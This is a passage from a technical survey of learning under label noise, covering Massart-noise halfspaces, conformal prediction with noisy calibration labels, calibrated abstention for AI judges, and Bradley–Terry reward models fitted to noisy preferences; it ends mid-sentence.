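Later work has therefore tried to reach r + ε with fewer labels. Suppose that all inputs have length at most 1 and lie at least a distance γ, the margin, from the boundary. In *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025) cut the number of labels needed from about 1/(γ⁴ε³) to about 1/(γ²ε²). For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number falls from ten billion to one million. A learner with unlimited computing time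 would need about ten thousand.

Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, independently reached the same figure with a simple algorithm. It keeps a weight for each feature and processes one labelled example at a time, pushing the weights towards that example's label. The push is proportional to 2r if the current rule agrees with the label and to 2 − 2r if it disagrees, and it is stronger for inputs near the current boundary. With r = 10%, these factors are 0.2 and 1.8, so the pushes balance when the rule disagrees with 10% of the labels. This helps explain why the method's guarantee is stated in terms of the cap rather than the average flip rate.

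Much more is possible when the inputs follow a normal distribution, as Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*. If the boundary passes through the centre of the distribution, a polynomial-time algorithm can bring the error rate as close as desired to the average flip rate. If the boundary may lie anywhere, the known algorithms take longer than any polynomial in the number of features and 1/ε, and there is evidence that this is unavoidable. The paper's algorithm also checks its assumptions, and either rejects the data or certifies that its answer is close to the best possible.

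How the noise is distributed can matter more than how much there is. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) studies boundaries far from the centre, where one class is rare. Its method estimates the boundary's direction by averaging the inputs that carry the rarer label. Suppose 1% of inputs are true 0s. If 10% of all labels flip at random, about 92% of the observed 0s are false, and they come from all over the much larger class, so they obscure the direction of the true 0s. If the errors instead cluster near the boundary, the false 0s lie in roughly the same direction as the true ones, so the average still points the right way. The method works even when labels near the boundary are almost random, provided that the flip rate keeps falling with distance from it.

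With d features and a rare class about as small as the target error ε, their method needs about d/ε + 1/ε² labels, while the best known efficient method for constant noise needs about d/ε². For 10,000 features and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, their method needs about one million labels and the other about 100 million.

All these results assume that the boundary is fixed. If it drifts, old labels become outdated, and collecting more of them does not help. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) proves that the excess error then cannot fall below a level proportional to the square root of dΔ/(1 − 2r), where Δ is the amount of drift per step. Raising a constant flip rate from 0 to 40% more than doubles this level.

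### The Isotron

Menon and colleagues use an algorithm called the Isotron, which Kalai and Sastry introduced in 2009, for noise that depends on the distance from a flat boundary. They assume that the clean posterior is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the features, and that the noise satisfies the boundary-consistent conditions with this sum as its score. The noisy posterior is then also an increasing function of the same sum. The learner knows neither the weights nor the function, and the Isotron estimates them in turn:

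1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Compute the weighted sum for every training example and sort the examples by it.
3. Fit the increasing function that best matches the labels. Wherever an earlier value exceeds a later one, replace both by their average, and repeat until the values never fall. Sorted labels of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.
4. Subtract the fitted value from each label, multiply the difference by the example's features, and add the average of the results to the weights.
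5. Return to step 2 until the weights settle.

The fitted function estimates the noisy posterior, so it ranks the inputs correctly. If the two flip rates are equal, it also gives the best decisions. The proof uses a variant of the algorithm that limits how steeply the fitted function can rise.

In 2016, Menon and colleagues tested the Isotron on two sets of handwritten digits, USPS (0 against 9) and MNIST (6 against 7). They removed the digits nearest the boundary so that a flat boundary separated the rest perfectly, then flipped training labels, more often closer to the boundary. They compared the Isotron with ridge regression, which fits a straight line to the labels. They measured accuracy on clean labels and averaged it over 25 rounds of flips.

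| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ridge regression | Isotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 12% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| USPS | 27% | 89.9% | 92.4% |
| USPS | 38% | 74.1% | 78.6% |
| USPS | 44% | 61.9% | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 16% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 30% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 39% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| MNIST | 45% | 68.7% | 80.9% |

The Isotron did better than the straight line only when the noise was heavy. At 12% flips on USPS it did slightly worse, and its lead at 44% is within the sampling error. The experiment also favoured the Isotron, since the noise was generated to fit its assumptions.

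### Human errors on CIFAR images

CIFAR-N tests learners on real labelling errors. Crowd workers relabelled the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. The "aggregate" set uses the majority label, and the "worst" set uses a wrong label if any worker gave one.

Large neural networks can memorise wrong labels, so Zhu and colleagues used the noisy labels only to fit a linear classifier, without correcting for the noise. The classifier used the same DINOv2 features as their tests with random errors. In 2024 they compared the results with those of four leading methods designed for noisy labels, of which ProMix was the most accurate.

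| Label set | Wrong labels | Linear model on DINOv2 features | ProMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 9.0% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.2% | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 83.2% | 73.8% |

Much of the linear model's advantage probably comes from DINOv2's training on far more images, so the comparison does not show that ignoring noise beats correcting for it. A better test is to compare the linear model trained on clean labels with the same model trained on noisy ones. It reached 99.3% accuracy with clean CIFAR-10 labels. Training on the worst set of human labels, 40% of which are wrong, lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas random errors in half of the labels lowered it by only 0.2. This fits the tipping points for concentrated errors, because people tend to confuse similar classes.

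Noisy labels reduce accuracy more when a whole network is trained on them. *Step-E* (2025) trained all of ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on the aggregate set, where 9% of the labels are wrong. In a single run, the network reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 85.9% when trained on clean labels. That is a loss of 2 points, while the linear model lost 0.6. Filtering out suspect labels raised the network's accuracy to 85.3%.

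The features can also be learned from the training images themselves. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) first trained networks on the CIFAR images without any labels and then on the noisy ones, and found consistent gains on both CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. But a network that starts with good features can still end up fitting the wrong labels if all its weights continue to be trained. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) observed this in two pretrained networks after fine-tuning them on CIFAR-N and other noisy labels well past the point where test accuracy peaked.

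That study used the benchmark to see whether a trained model can reveal which labels are wrong. The linear model came within a point of its clean-label score on every set except the worst, so the ten-class version leaves little room for improvement in accuracy. The hundred-class version leaves more.

### Choosing a model with noisy validation labels

A developer usually trains several models and keeps the one that does best on held-out validation data. If the validation labels are noisy too, the Bayes classifier still scores best, provided the chance that a label is flipped depends only on the instance and is below one half. But the candidates are all imperfect, and noise can change their ranking.

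Suppose every true label is certain. The labeller errs 45% of the time on 10% of inputs and never errs on the rest. Model A gets every input with noisy labels wrong and everything else right. Model B gets every input with noisy labels right but gets 3% of all inputs wrong, all of them correctly labelled.

| | Error on clean labels | Error on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 0% | 4.5% |
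| Model A | 10% | 5.5% |
| Model B | 3% | 7.5% |

Model A scores better on the noisy validation labels, even though it makes more than three times as many mistakes as model B. Its errors on 10% of inputs add only 0.10 × (1 − 2 × 0.45) = 0.01 to its noisy risk, because 45% of the labels there are wrong. Model B's errors on 3% of inputs add the full 0.03. A larger validation set makes it more likely that model A is chosen.

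Constant noise cannot cause this reversal. As Diochnos explains, it turns a clean error rate R into ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R for every model, so the models keep their order. When the flip rate varies, Menon and colleagues show that weighting each validation example by 1/(1 − 2ρ(x)) restores the order. In the table, the weights would be 10 on the noisy inputs and 1 elsewhere, which would turn the added risks of 0.01 and 0.03 back into 0.10 and 0.03. But the developer has to know the flip rate at each input, which cannot be determined from noisy labels alone.

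A small set of trusted labels avoids the problem. On 200 of them, model A would make about 20 mistakes and model B about 6, and B would make fewer mistakes than A more than 99% of the time. Yet developers often tune on noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues set their linear classifier's parameters by cross-validation on the noisy labels, and *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* chose its learning rates on a tenth of the training data, which also had noisy labels.

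## Do prediction sets still cover the true label when the calibration labels are noisy?

Developers also use held-out labels to measure how far people can trust a model's answers. One approach is to output a set of possible labels instead of a single one. A doctor might see {healthy} for one patient and {healthy, sick} for another, with a guarantee that 90% of such sets contain the patient's true condition. The probability that a set contains the clean label is called its coverage. Conformal prediction methods build sets with this guarantee from any model, however inaccurate. When the held-out labels are noisy, the guarantee applies to the noisy label instead of the clean one.

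### From scores to sets

The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train a model on one part of the data and keep n other labelled examples for calibration.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
3. Compute the score of each calibration example with its recorded label and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
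4. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the prediction set contains the example's label. This holds however accurate the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets. The 90% is an average over all inputs, so coverage can be higher on easy inputs and lower on hard ones.

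The argument works only if the new score and the calibration scores come from the same kind of label. If the calibration labels are noisy, the new score must come from the new input's noisy label, so the 90% guarantee applies to the label the labeller would have given. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) gives a general condition under which the guarantee extends to the clean label. For every threshold, the noisy label's score must be at least as likely to exceed the threshold as the clean label's score is.

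### Coverage at a single input

With two classes and instance-only noise, we can calculate the difference exactly. There are only four possible sets at an input x, and the formula for the noisy posterior gives the coverage of each:

| Set at x | Covers the clean label | Covers the noisy label | Clean minus noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | η | (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ | ρ(2η − 1) |
| {0} | 1 − η | 1 − (1 − 2ρ)η − ρ | −ρ(2η − 1) |
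| {0, 1} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A set containing only the Bayes classifier's label covers the clean label more often than the noisy one, by ρ|2η − 1|, and a set containing only the other label covers the clean label less often by the same amount. For example, if η = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, the set {1} covers the clean label 90% of the time and the noisy label 74% of the time.

Averaging these differences over all inputs gives the gap between clean and noisy coverage. If every single-label set contains the Bayes label, clean coverage is at least as high as noisy coverage on every input, so it also reaches the target on average. The model's probabilities can be badly wrong as long as it ranks the Bayes label first. A model that has learned the noisy posterior does this whenever the flip rate is below one half, because such noise doesn't move the decision boundary.

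Prediction sets can cover the true label less often than the target if the model is confidently wrong where the labels are noisiest. The model from the earlier example errs on exactly the 10% of inputs where the labeller errs 45% of the time, and is right everywhere else. If it is equally confident in all its answers and the target is 94%, single-label sets pass calibration because they cover the noisy label 94.5% of the time, but they cover the true label only 90% of the time. On the inputs where the model is wrong, the labeller makes the same mistake 45% of the time, and these shared mistakes count as successes in calibration.

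### More than two classes

Einbinder and colleagues' Proposition 2 extends the result to K classes. It requires that, at each input, the noise moves no class's probability further from 1/K and keeps the classes in the same order of probability. It also requires that no label outside a prediction set is more probable than one inside it.

Under these conditions, classes with a clean probability above 1/K lose probability to the rest. Because a set includes the most likely classes first, every class that loses probability enters before any class that gains it. Noise therefore cannot raise the total probability of the labels in the set, so the set covers the clean label at least as often as the noisy one. Symmetric noise meets both conditions when its rate is below the tipping point of (K − 1)/K.

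Their Corollary 2 also limits how far coverage can exceed the target. Suppose that, with probability ε, a uniform draw from all K classes replaces the true label. If the classifier ranks the classes correctly, then

1 − α ≤ clean coverage ≤ 1 − α + ε(K − 1)/K + 1/(n + 1).

The term ε(K − 1)/K is the share of labels that change. It is smaller than ε because the random draw sometimes picks the true label. With a large calibration set, a 90% target and 5% of the labels wrong, clean coverage is therefore between 90% and about 95%.

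To test this on human errors, Einbinder and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They treated the majority vote as the clean label and calibrated on a single annotator's labels, which were wrong for about 5% of images. With a 90% target, the sets covered the clean label about 93% of the time after noisy calibration, compared with 90% after clean calibration. The classifier's single best guess matched the majority vote on 93% of images and the single annotator on 90%, also a three-point gap. Noisy calibration also made the sets larger. For one picture of a cat, the set grew from {cat} to {cat, dog}, and for one picture of a car, from {car} to {car, ship, cat}.

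### When noise hides a rare class

Einbinder and colleagues also simulated a ten-class problem with 5% of the training and calibration labels wrong and a coverage target of 90%. When the errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, coverage rose to about 94% for a classifier that used the true probabilities. Coverage also stayed above the target when the errors mixed up the same classes that the classifier tended to confuse. But when they relabelled examples of the rarest classes as the most common class, coverage fell below 90%. They point out that medical labels can have errors like these, because labellers may mistake a rare abnormal case for a normal one.

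A two-class example shows how this happens. Suppose 12% of patients with identical test results are sick, and the labeller records 40% of the sick patients as healthy but makes no other errors. Then only 7.2% of the patients are labelled sick. The set {healthy} covers 92.8% of the recorded labels, which meets a 90% target, but it covers only 88% of the true conditions because it misses every sick patient.

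Both flip rates are below one half in this example, and "healthy" is the most likely label with or without the noise. The noise therefore doesn't change the best decision, but it does break the coverage guarantee. For label-dependent noise, the coverage of {0} is higher on noisy labels than on clean ones by ρ1η − ρ0(1 − η), the net share of labels that change from 1 to 0. The difference is 4.8% here, because the errors make the noisy labels look more predictable than the true ones.

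The impossibility result, Proposition 3, uses the same idea. For any noise that changes the overall label frequencies, Einbinder and colleagues construct a score for which noisy calibration gives lower coverage than clean calibration. The score is 0 for labels that the noise makes more common and 1 for all others, so for the patients it is 0 for "healthy" and 1 for "sick". With clean labels, 12% of the scores are 1, so a 90% target requires a threshold of 1, and every set contains both labels. With noisy labels, only 7.2% of the scores are 1, so the threshold is 0 and every set is {healthy}.

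A developer who knows that at most a share ε of the labels is wrong can protect coverage of the clean labels by raising the target by ε. The clean and noisy labels agree on the remaining cases, so clean coverage is at most ε below noisy coverage. If at most 5% of labels are wrong, a 95% target on noisy labels guarantees at least 90% coverage on clean ones, whatever the pattern of errors. Einbinder and colleagues give a related correction based on the distance between the clean and noisy distributions, but warn that this distance is hard to estimate without clean labels.

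### How noise makes sets uninformative

Conservative coverage can make the sets useless. With two classes and a flip rate ρ below one half, a single-label set misses the noisy label with probability at least ρ, even if the true label is certain and the set contains it. The average miss rate must not exceed α, so if α is less than ρ, some sets must contain both labels, and at most a share α/ρ of the inputs can have single-label sets.

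| Flip rate at every input | Target 90% | Target 95% | Target 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 40% | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

These are the largest possible shares of single-label sets, and the actual shares can be much smaller. Suppose every true label is certain, the flip rate is 20% everywhere, and a model has learned the noisy posterior exactly. In a large calibration set, about 80% of the recorded labels score 0.2 and the rest score 0.8. For a 90% target, the threshold is therefore 0.8, and every set contains both labels. The sets don't show which label is correct, even though the model's most likely label is always right.

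More classes make the problem worse if the errors are spread evenly. With ten classes and 20% of labels wrong, each wrong label appears about 2.2% of the time. To cover 90% of noisy labels, a set must contain the correct label and five wrong ones. With 100 classes, it must contain 50 wrong ones as well as the correct label. If the labeller confuses each class with only one other, two labels are enough.

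### Measuring the inflation and removing it

To reduce this waste, we need to estimate how far clean coverage exceeds noisy coverage. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024) estimate this gap separately for each class in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*. They aim for sets that contain the true label for at least 90% of sick patients and at least 90% of healthy ones, which 90% coverage averaged over all patients does not ensure. The standard method sets a separate threshold for each label k, using only the calibration examples recorded as k.

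Their coverage inflation factor compares two groups of inputs, those whose true label is k and those whose recorded label is k:

Δₖ(t) = P(s(X, k) ≤ t | Y = k) − P(s(X, k) ≤ t | Ỹ = k).

At threshold t, Δₖ is the share of cases with true label k whose prediction set contains k, minus the same share among cases recorded as k. Sesia and colleagues prove that, for cases with true label k, standard calibration gives coverage of at least 1 − α plus the expected value of Δₖ at the chosen threshold. If there are no tied scores, coverage exceeds this bound by at most 1/(nₖ + 1), where nₖ is the number of calibration examples recorded as k. The result holds for any kind of label noise. The sets are larger than they need to be when Δₖ is positive, and they cover too few true cases when it is negative.

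The factor contains the clean label, so we cannot compute it directly from noisy data. Sesia and colleagues therefore assume class-conditional noise. Under this assumption, the cases recorded as k are a mixture of true classes, and their score distribution mixes the score distributions of those classes in the same proportions. If we know the proportions, we can solve for the score distribution of each true class.

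Suppose 80% of the patients recorded as sick really are sick, and 80% of those recorded as healthy really are healthy. At some threshold, the set contains "sick" for 74% of patients recorded as sick and for 26% of those recorded as healthy. Let a and b be the corresponding shares among the truly sick and truly healthy. Then

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.74 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.26,

which gives a = 0.90 and b = 0.10. The threshold already covers 90% of sick patients, so the inflation factor is 16 percentage points. Standard calibration would keep raising the threshold until the sets contained "sick" for 90% of the patients recorded as sick. The corrected method can stop at 74%, apart from a safety margin for sampling error.

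That margin can be large. For this example, Sesia and colleagues' formula gives about 6 points with 1,000 calibration examples per recorded class and about 2 points with 10,000. They also propose a more optimistic version that uses the correction only where it lowers the threshold. This version gave smaller prediction sets in their simulations, but its guarantee requires a stronger assumption about the inflation factor.

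Separate thresholds already give some protection against noise that hides a rare class. Sesia and colleagues prove that class-conditional noise cannot reduce standard calibration's coverage below its target for any class k if cases that truly belong to k tend to score lower for k than other cases do. The example in which 12% of patients are sick is borderline, because all the patients have the same test results and so the same score for "sick". That score equals the threshold for "sick", so every set includes "sick" and every sick patient is covered, but every set also includes the other label.

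The correction requires knowing the mixture proportions. A developer who randomised the labels to protect privacy knows them exactly. Others can estimate them from a small clean sample by comparing a classifier's predictions for each true label with its predictions for each recorded one. Sesia and colleagues tested the correction on CIFAR-10H, drawing one label per image from the annotators' answers. About 95.4% of these labels were correct. The researchers assumed that errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, although people confuse some classes more often than others. Their method still reached the 90% target with smaller prediction sets than standard calibration, and its advantage grew with the size of the calibration set.

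### Many classes and labels that arrive one at a time

With 100 classes, a full noise matrix has 9,900 free entries. Symmetric noise needs only one number, the probability e of each particular wrong label. A set that contains |C| labels then covers the noisy label with probability (1 − Ke) × clean coverage + e|C|. Averaging over inputs and rearranging gives

clean coverage = (noisy coverage − e × average set size) / (1 − Ke).

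A developer who knows e can lower the threshold until the right-hand side reaches the target. With 100 classes and 20% of labels wrong, single-label sets that cover 72% of the noisy labels cover 90% of the clean ones. Standard calibration would make the sets much larger because it requires them to cover 90% of the noisy labels.

Dividing by 1 − Ke also multiplies any sampling error, fivefold with two classes and a flip rate of 40%.

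The same formula works when labels arrive in a stream. Online conformal methods adjust the threshold as they go, raising it when too many recent sets have missed the recorded label. Einbinder and colleagues prove that these methods remain conservative in the long run if, at each step, the expected loss on the clean label is no higher than on the noisy one. The methods don't require the flip rate, but they produce the same oversized sets. With two classes and a known flip rate of 20%, a developer could instead count each single-label set that contains the noisy label as 4/3 of a success and each one that misses it as −1/3. These values are meaningless for an individual case, but their long-run average equals the clean coverage.

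A correction that assumes a single flip rate can fail when the true rate varies between inputs. Suppose the labeller makes no errors on half of the inputs and errs 20% of the time on the rest, an average of 10%. The model gives single-label sets on the reliably labelled half, where it is right 85% of the time, and two-label sets elsewhere. Overall coverage is then 92.5% for both clean and noisy labels. A correction that assumes a 10% flip rate everywhere would estimate clean coverage at (0.925 − 0.1 × 1.5)/0.8, or about 97%, where 1.5 is the average set size. If the target were 95%, the developer would accept these sets even though their true coverage is below the target. A correction for instance-only noise has to use the flip rate at the inputs that get single-label sets, which cannot be determined from noisy labels alone.

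### Accepting some AI judgments and withholding others

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a similar calibration method to decide when to trust a language model's judgment of which of two answers is better. The model judges each pair twice, once in each order, and the method averages the two probabilities for the same answer. This reduces the effect of any preference for the answer that comes first. The method accepts the judgment if the average is far enough from 50% and abstains otherwise.

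The user chooses α, the highest acceptable error rate among accepted judgments. On a calibration set with human preferences, the method finds the loosest threshold at which the number of errors is at most α times the number of accepted judgments, minus 1. With α = 10%, for example, 100 accepted judgments may include at most 9 errors. Subtracting 1 allows for an error on the next, unseen case.

MT-Bench is a set of conversations with human preferences between AI answers. When Llama-3.1-70B judged every pair of answers, its choice differed from the human preference on 24.5% of them. At α = 10%, it accepted 54.3% of pairs, and its choice differed on 9.8% of those. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller judge, accepted only 24.6% of pairs, and its choice differed on 9.7% of those.

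These error rates measure disagreement with the recorded human preference. If people independently record the wrong preference with probability ρ, a true error rate of r again appears as ρ + (1 − 2ρ)r. At α = 10% and ρ = 5%, the true error rate must be at most about 5.6% to pass. If ρ reaches 10%, even a perfect judge disagrees with 10% of the labels, so a threshold can pass only by luck. Random errors in the human labels make the guarantee safer but reduce the number of judgments the system can accept.

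Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, measured this effect directly. Their method splits an AI model's response about an image into separate claims, asks the same model whether each claim is true, and keeps only those for which the model's probability of "yes" is high enough. If no claim passes, the system abstains. They calibrated the cutoff on 400 images and tested it on 100, with a target error of 10%. Because they searched over many cutoffs, the formal guarantee was weaker, at 17%.

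They then flipped a random share of the calibration labels and measured errors against the original labels, averaging over 20 rounds of flips. For the model LLaVA-1.5, the results were:

| Calibration labels flipped | Average share of false claims per response | Responses withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | below 0.1% | 77.1% |

The errors fell partly because a withheld response counts as having no false claims. Among the remaining responses, the share of false claims still fell from about 7% without flips to about 0.3% with 10% flips.

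This way of counting also explains how the method could pass a 10% test when 15% of the labels were wrong. Even if only true claims were left, about 15% of them would still be labelled "false". After a margin for sampling error, the average error over all 400 calibration responses had to be no higher than about 4.6%, so the method could keep at most about 31% of the responses and had to withhold the rest. SCOPE leaves abstentions out of the error rate, so abstaining more often cannot offset the label errors in the same way.

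Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that their test covers only symmetric errors. Systematic errors need not raise the apparent error rate, and could produce a cutoff that lets through too many false claims. Systematic errors are a realistic concern here because AI models supplied the factuality labels. On two of the three tasks, GPT-5.4 labelled the claims, and a human who checked 372 of them agreed with 86% of the labels. If the labelling model and the model it checks both treat a plausible falsehood as true, calibration counts it as correct.

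The Open Proof Corpus illustrates how much the pattern of errors matters. Suppose an AI judge accepts a batch of proofs, and human judges reject 10% of them. If the human judges misjudge 5% of sound proofs and 5% of flawed ones, about 5.6% of the accepted proofs are flawed. If they never reject a sound proof but miss 8.4% of the flawed ones, the figure is about 10.9%. The batch would meet a 10% limit on flawed proofs only in the first case.

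## What can a reward model recover when preference errors depend on the reward gap?

A preference between two AI responses is another kind of label. An annotator reads two responses, A and B, to the same prompt and chooses the one they think is better. The input x is the prompt with both responses, and the label is 1 if the annotator chooses A. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. The model gives each response a score, called its reward, which is used to select responses or to train a language model to write better ones.

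Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let r be the true reward and let the reward gap Δ be r(A) − r(B). The probability that an annotator prefers A is then a logistic function of the gap:

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no gap, so choices can reveal rewards only up to a constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that a neural network can recover rewards up to that constant, given enough comparisons and a smooth enough reward function.

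They also offer one explanation for the randomness, in which each annotator adds a personal bias to the true reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley–Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader probabilistic model of rewards.

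Here, σ(Δ) is the clean posterior, which allows for real differences in taste, and flips are mistakes on top of it. If we instead counted every choice of the lower-reward response as an error, the Bradley–Terry model would be a kind of label noise with a flip rate of σ(−|Δ|). Such errors would be common. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) scored responses with a large reward model and drew 300,000 choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of those choices favored the lower-scoring response.

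### Adding mistakes

Suppose annotators record the opposite of what they prefer with probability f(|Δ|), which depends only on the size of the gap. They might misread close pairs more often, for example. The probability that the recorded choice is A becomes

G(Δ) = (1 − f(|Δ|)) σ(Δ) + f(|Δ|) (1 − σ(Δ)).

Preference errors that depend on the reward gap are posterior-dependent noise, because the gap determines the clean posterior. As before, flip rates below one half keep the noisy preference probability G(Δ) on the same side of 1/2 as the clean probability σ(Δ), which preserves the sign of every gap.

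The formula assumes the same flip rate for both true preferences. Annotators who favour whichever response comes first break this assumption, but shuffling the responses restores it. Suppose they flip 10% of true preferences for the first response and 30% for the second. If each response is equally likely to come first, the average flip rate is 20% whichever response they truly prefer. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses shuffling to reduce unequal flip rates to a single average rate.

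Shuffling does not help if annotators favour a particular source. Nishimori and colleagues mention annotators who prefer GPT-4's responses to GPT-3's regardless of quality. Suppose 45% of annotators truly prefer GPT-4's response to some prompt, and 20% of the others choose it anyway because of its source. It then gets 56% of the recorded choices, so the majority label ranks the two responses wrongly, whichever is shown first.

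### Order, relative size and probability

How much of the reward a model can recover depends on what we assume about the flips. Suppose the flip rate is below one half for every pair but otherwise varies arbitrarily. The recorded choices then give the order of any two responses that annotators have compared. If the clean preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the choices also set a minimum for each reward gap, because flips can only move a preference towards 50%. For example, a recorded preference of 70% implies a gap of at least ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Any rewards that meet these minimums fit the data.

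If the flip rate depends only on the gap and G is increasing, a reward model can also recover the order of the gaps. If annotators choose A over B more often than C over D, A's reward gap over B must be larger than C's over D. As with other posterior-dependent noise, G is always increasing if the flip rate never rises with the gap.

The order of the gaps constrains their relative sizes. If annotators choose A over B exactly as often as B over C, the two gaps are equal, and B's reward lies halfway between the other two. If we set C's reward to 0 and A's to 1, B's is 0.5, a response halfway between B and C has reward 0.25, and so on. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that with a rich enough range of options, such comparisons fix the whole scale up to the choice of zero and unit. With only a few responses, they give inequalities. If the gap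 between A and B is larger than that between B and C, we know only that B's reward is between 0 and 0.5.

The assumption also has a testable consequence. If annotators choose A over B more often than they choose C over D, they must also choose A over C more often than B over D, because both are true exactly when r(A) + r(D) exceeds r(B) + r(C). Enough violations would show that no single scale of rewards explains the choices.

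But even perfect knowledge of G leaves the unit open, and the unit determines the clean preference probabilities. Suppose the flip rate falls with the gap as follows:

| True gap | Clean preference | Flip rate | Recorded preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.5% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 19.7% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.8% | 98.2% |

In every row, the recorded preference equals the clean preference for half the gap, so a gap of 2 is recorded as if it were a gap of 1. These annotators err most on close pairs, yet their choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly with every reward halved. No amount of data would distinguish them from annotators who make no mistakes and whose rewards are half as large. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies this kind of noise under the name "uncertain" labels. Its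 recorded preference is σ(Δ/ω), and the table shows the case ω = 2.

A second annotator doesn't reveal the slip rate f, as a second judge could for a question with one right answer. Two people may sincerely prefer different responses, so they agree with probability G² + (1 − G)², which depends only on G. Asking the same annotator twice is more promising, because the preference should stay the same while a slip may not recur. If slips are independent, f can be calculated from how often the annotator's two answers agree. The clean preference probabilities then follow from f, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts them into the size of each gap.

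| What is known about the flips | What the choices determine |
|---|---|
| Below one half on every pair | The order of compared responses and a minimum for each gap |
| Also a function of the gap alone, with G increasing | The order of the gaps and, with rich comparisons, rewards up to zero and unit |
| Also the flip rate at each gap | Clean preference probabilities, and rewards up to a constant |

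### What a fitted Bradley–Terry model gets wrong

Developers rarely reconstruct the scale from the order of the gaps. They fit the Bradley–Terry model directly and so treat the recorded preferences as clean ones. A pair with recorded preference G then appears to have a gap of ln(G/(1 − G)). If annotators flip 30% of all choices, the apparent gaps are:

| True gap | Recorded preference | Apparent gap | Apparent gap as a share of the true one |
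|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.9% | 0.20 | 39% |
| 1 | 59.2% | 0.37 | 37% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 0.63 | 31% |
| 5 | 69.7% | 0.83 | 17% |

Small reward gaps all shrink to about 40% of their size, which is close to rescaling the reward by a constant. Large gaps shrink by a much larger factor, because recorded preference probabilities cannot exceed 70%, which limits the apparent gap to 0.85.

The apparent gaps also don't add up. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, the two smaller gaps appear as 0.37 each, which puts A 0.75 above C, but the direct comparison puts A only 0.63 above C. A reward model gives each response one score, so its gaps must add up and can't match all three apparent gaps. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted gaps are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.67, and none matches the recorded preferences.

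When annotators compare some pairs more often than others, the fitted reward model can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose the true rewards are 5 for A, 4 for B, 2 for M and 0 for C, and annotators compare only A with C, B with M, and M with C. The fitted gap between A and C is 0.83 instead of 5. Each gap of 2 is fitted as 0.63, so B ends up 1.26 above C and ranks above A. The model still ranks B above A if annotators also compare the two directly, but only a hundredth as often as the other pairs, because the recorded choices favour A but carry too little weight to change the ranking.

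Such gaps in coverage are normal. As Sun and colleagues point out, a typical dataset compares each response only once, so a reward model has to rely on features that responses share.

### When the size of a gap matters

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This uses only the order of the scores, so compressing the scores does no harm as long as their order is right.

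Training a language model against the scores is different. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original, which discourages large changes in behaviour. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and r̂ is the fitted reward, the best new model has probabilities

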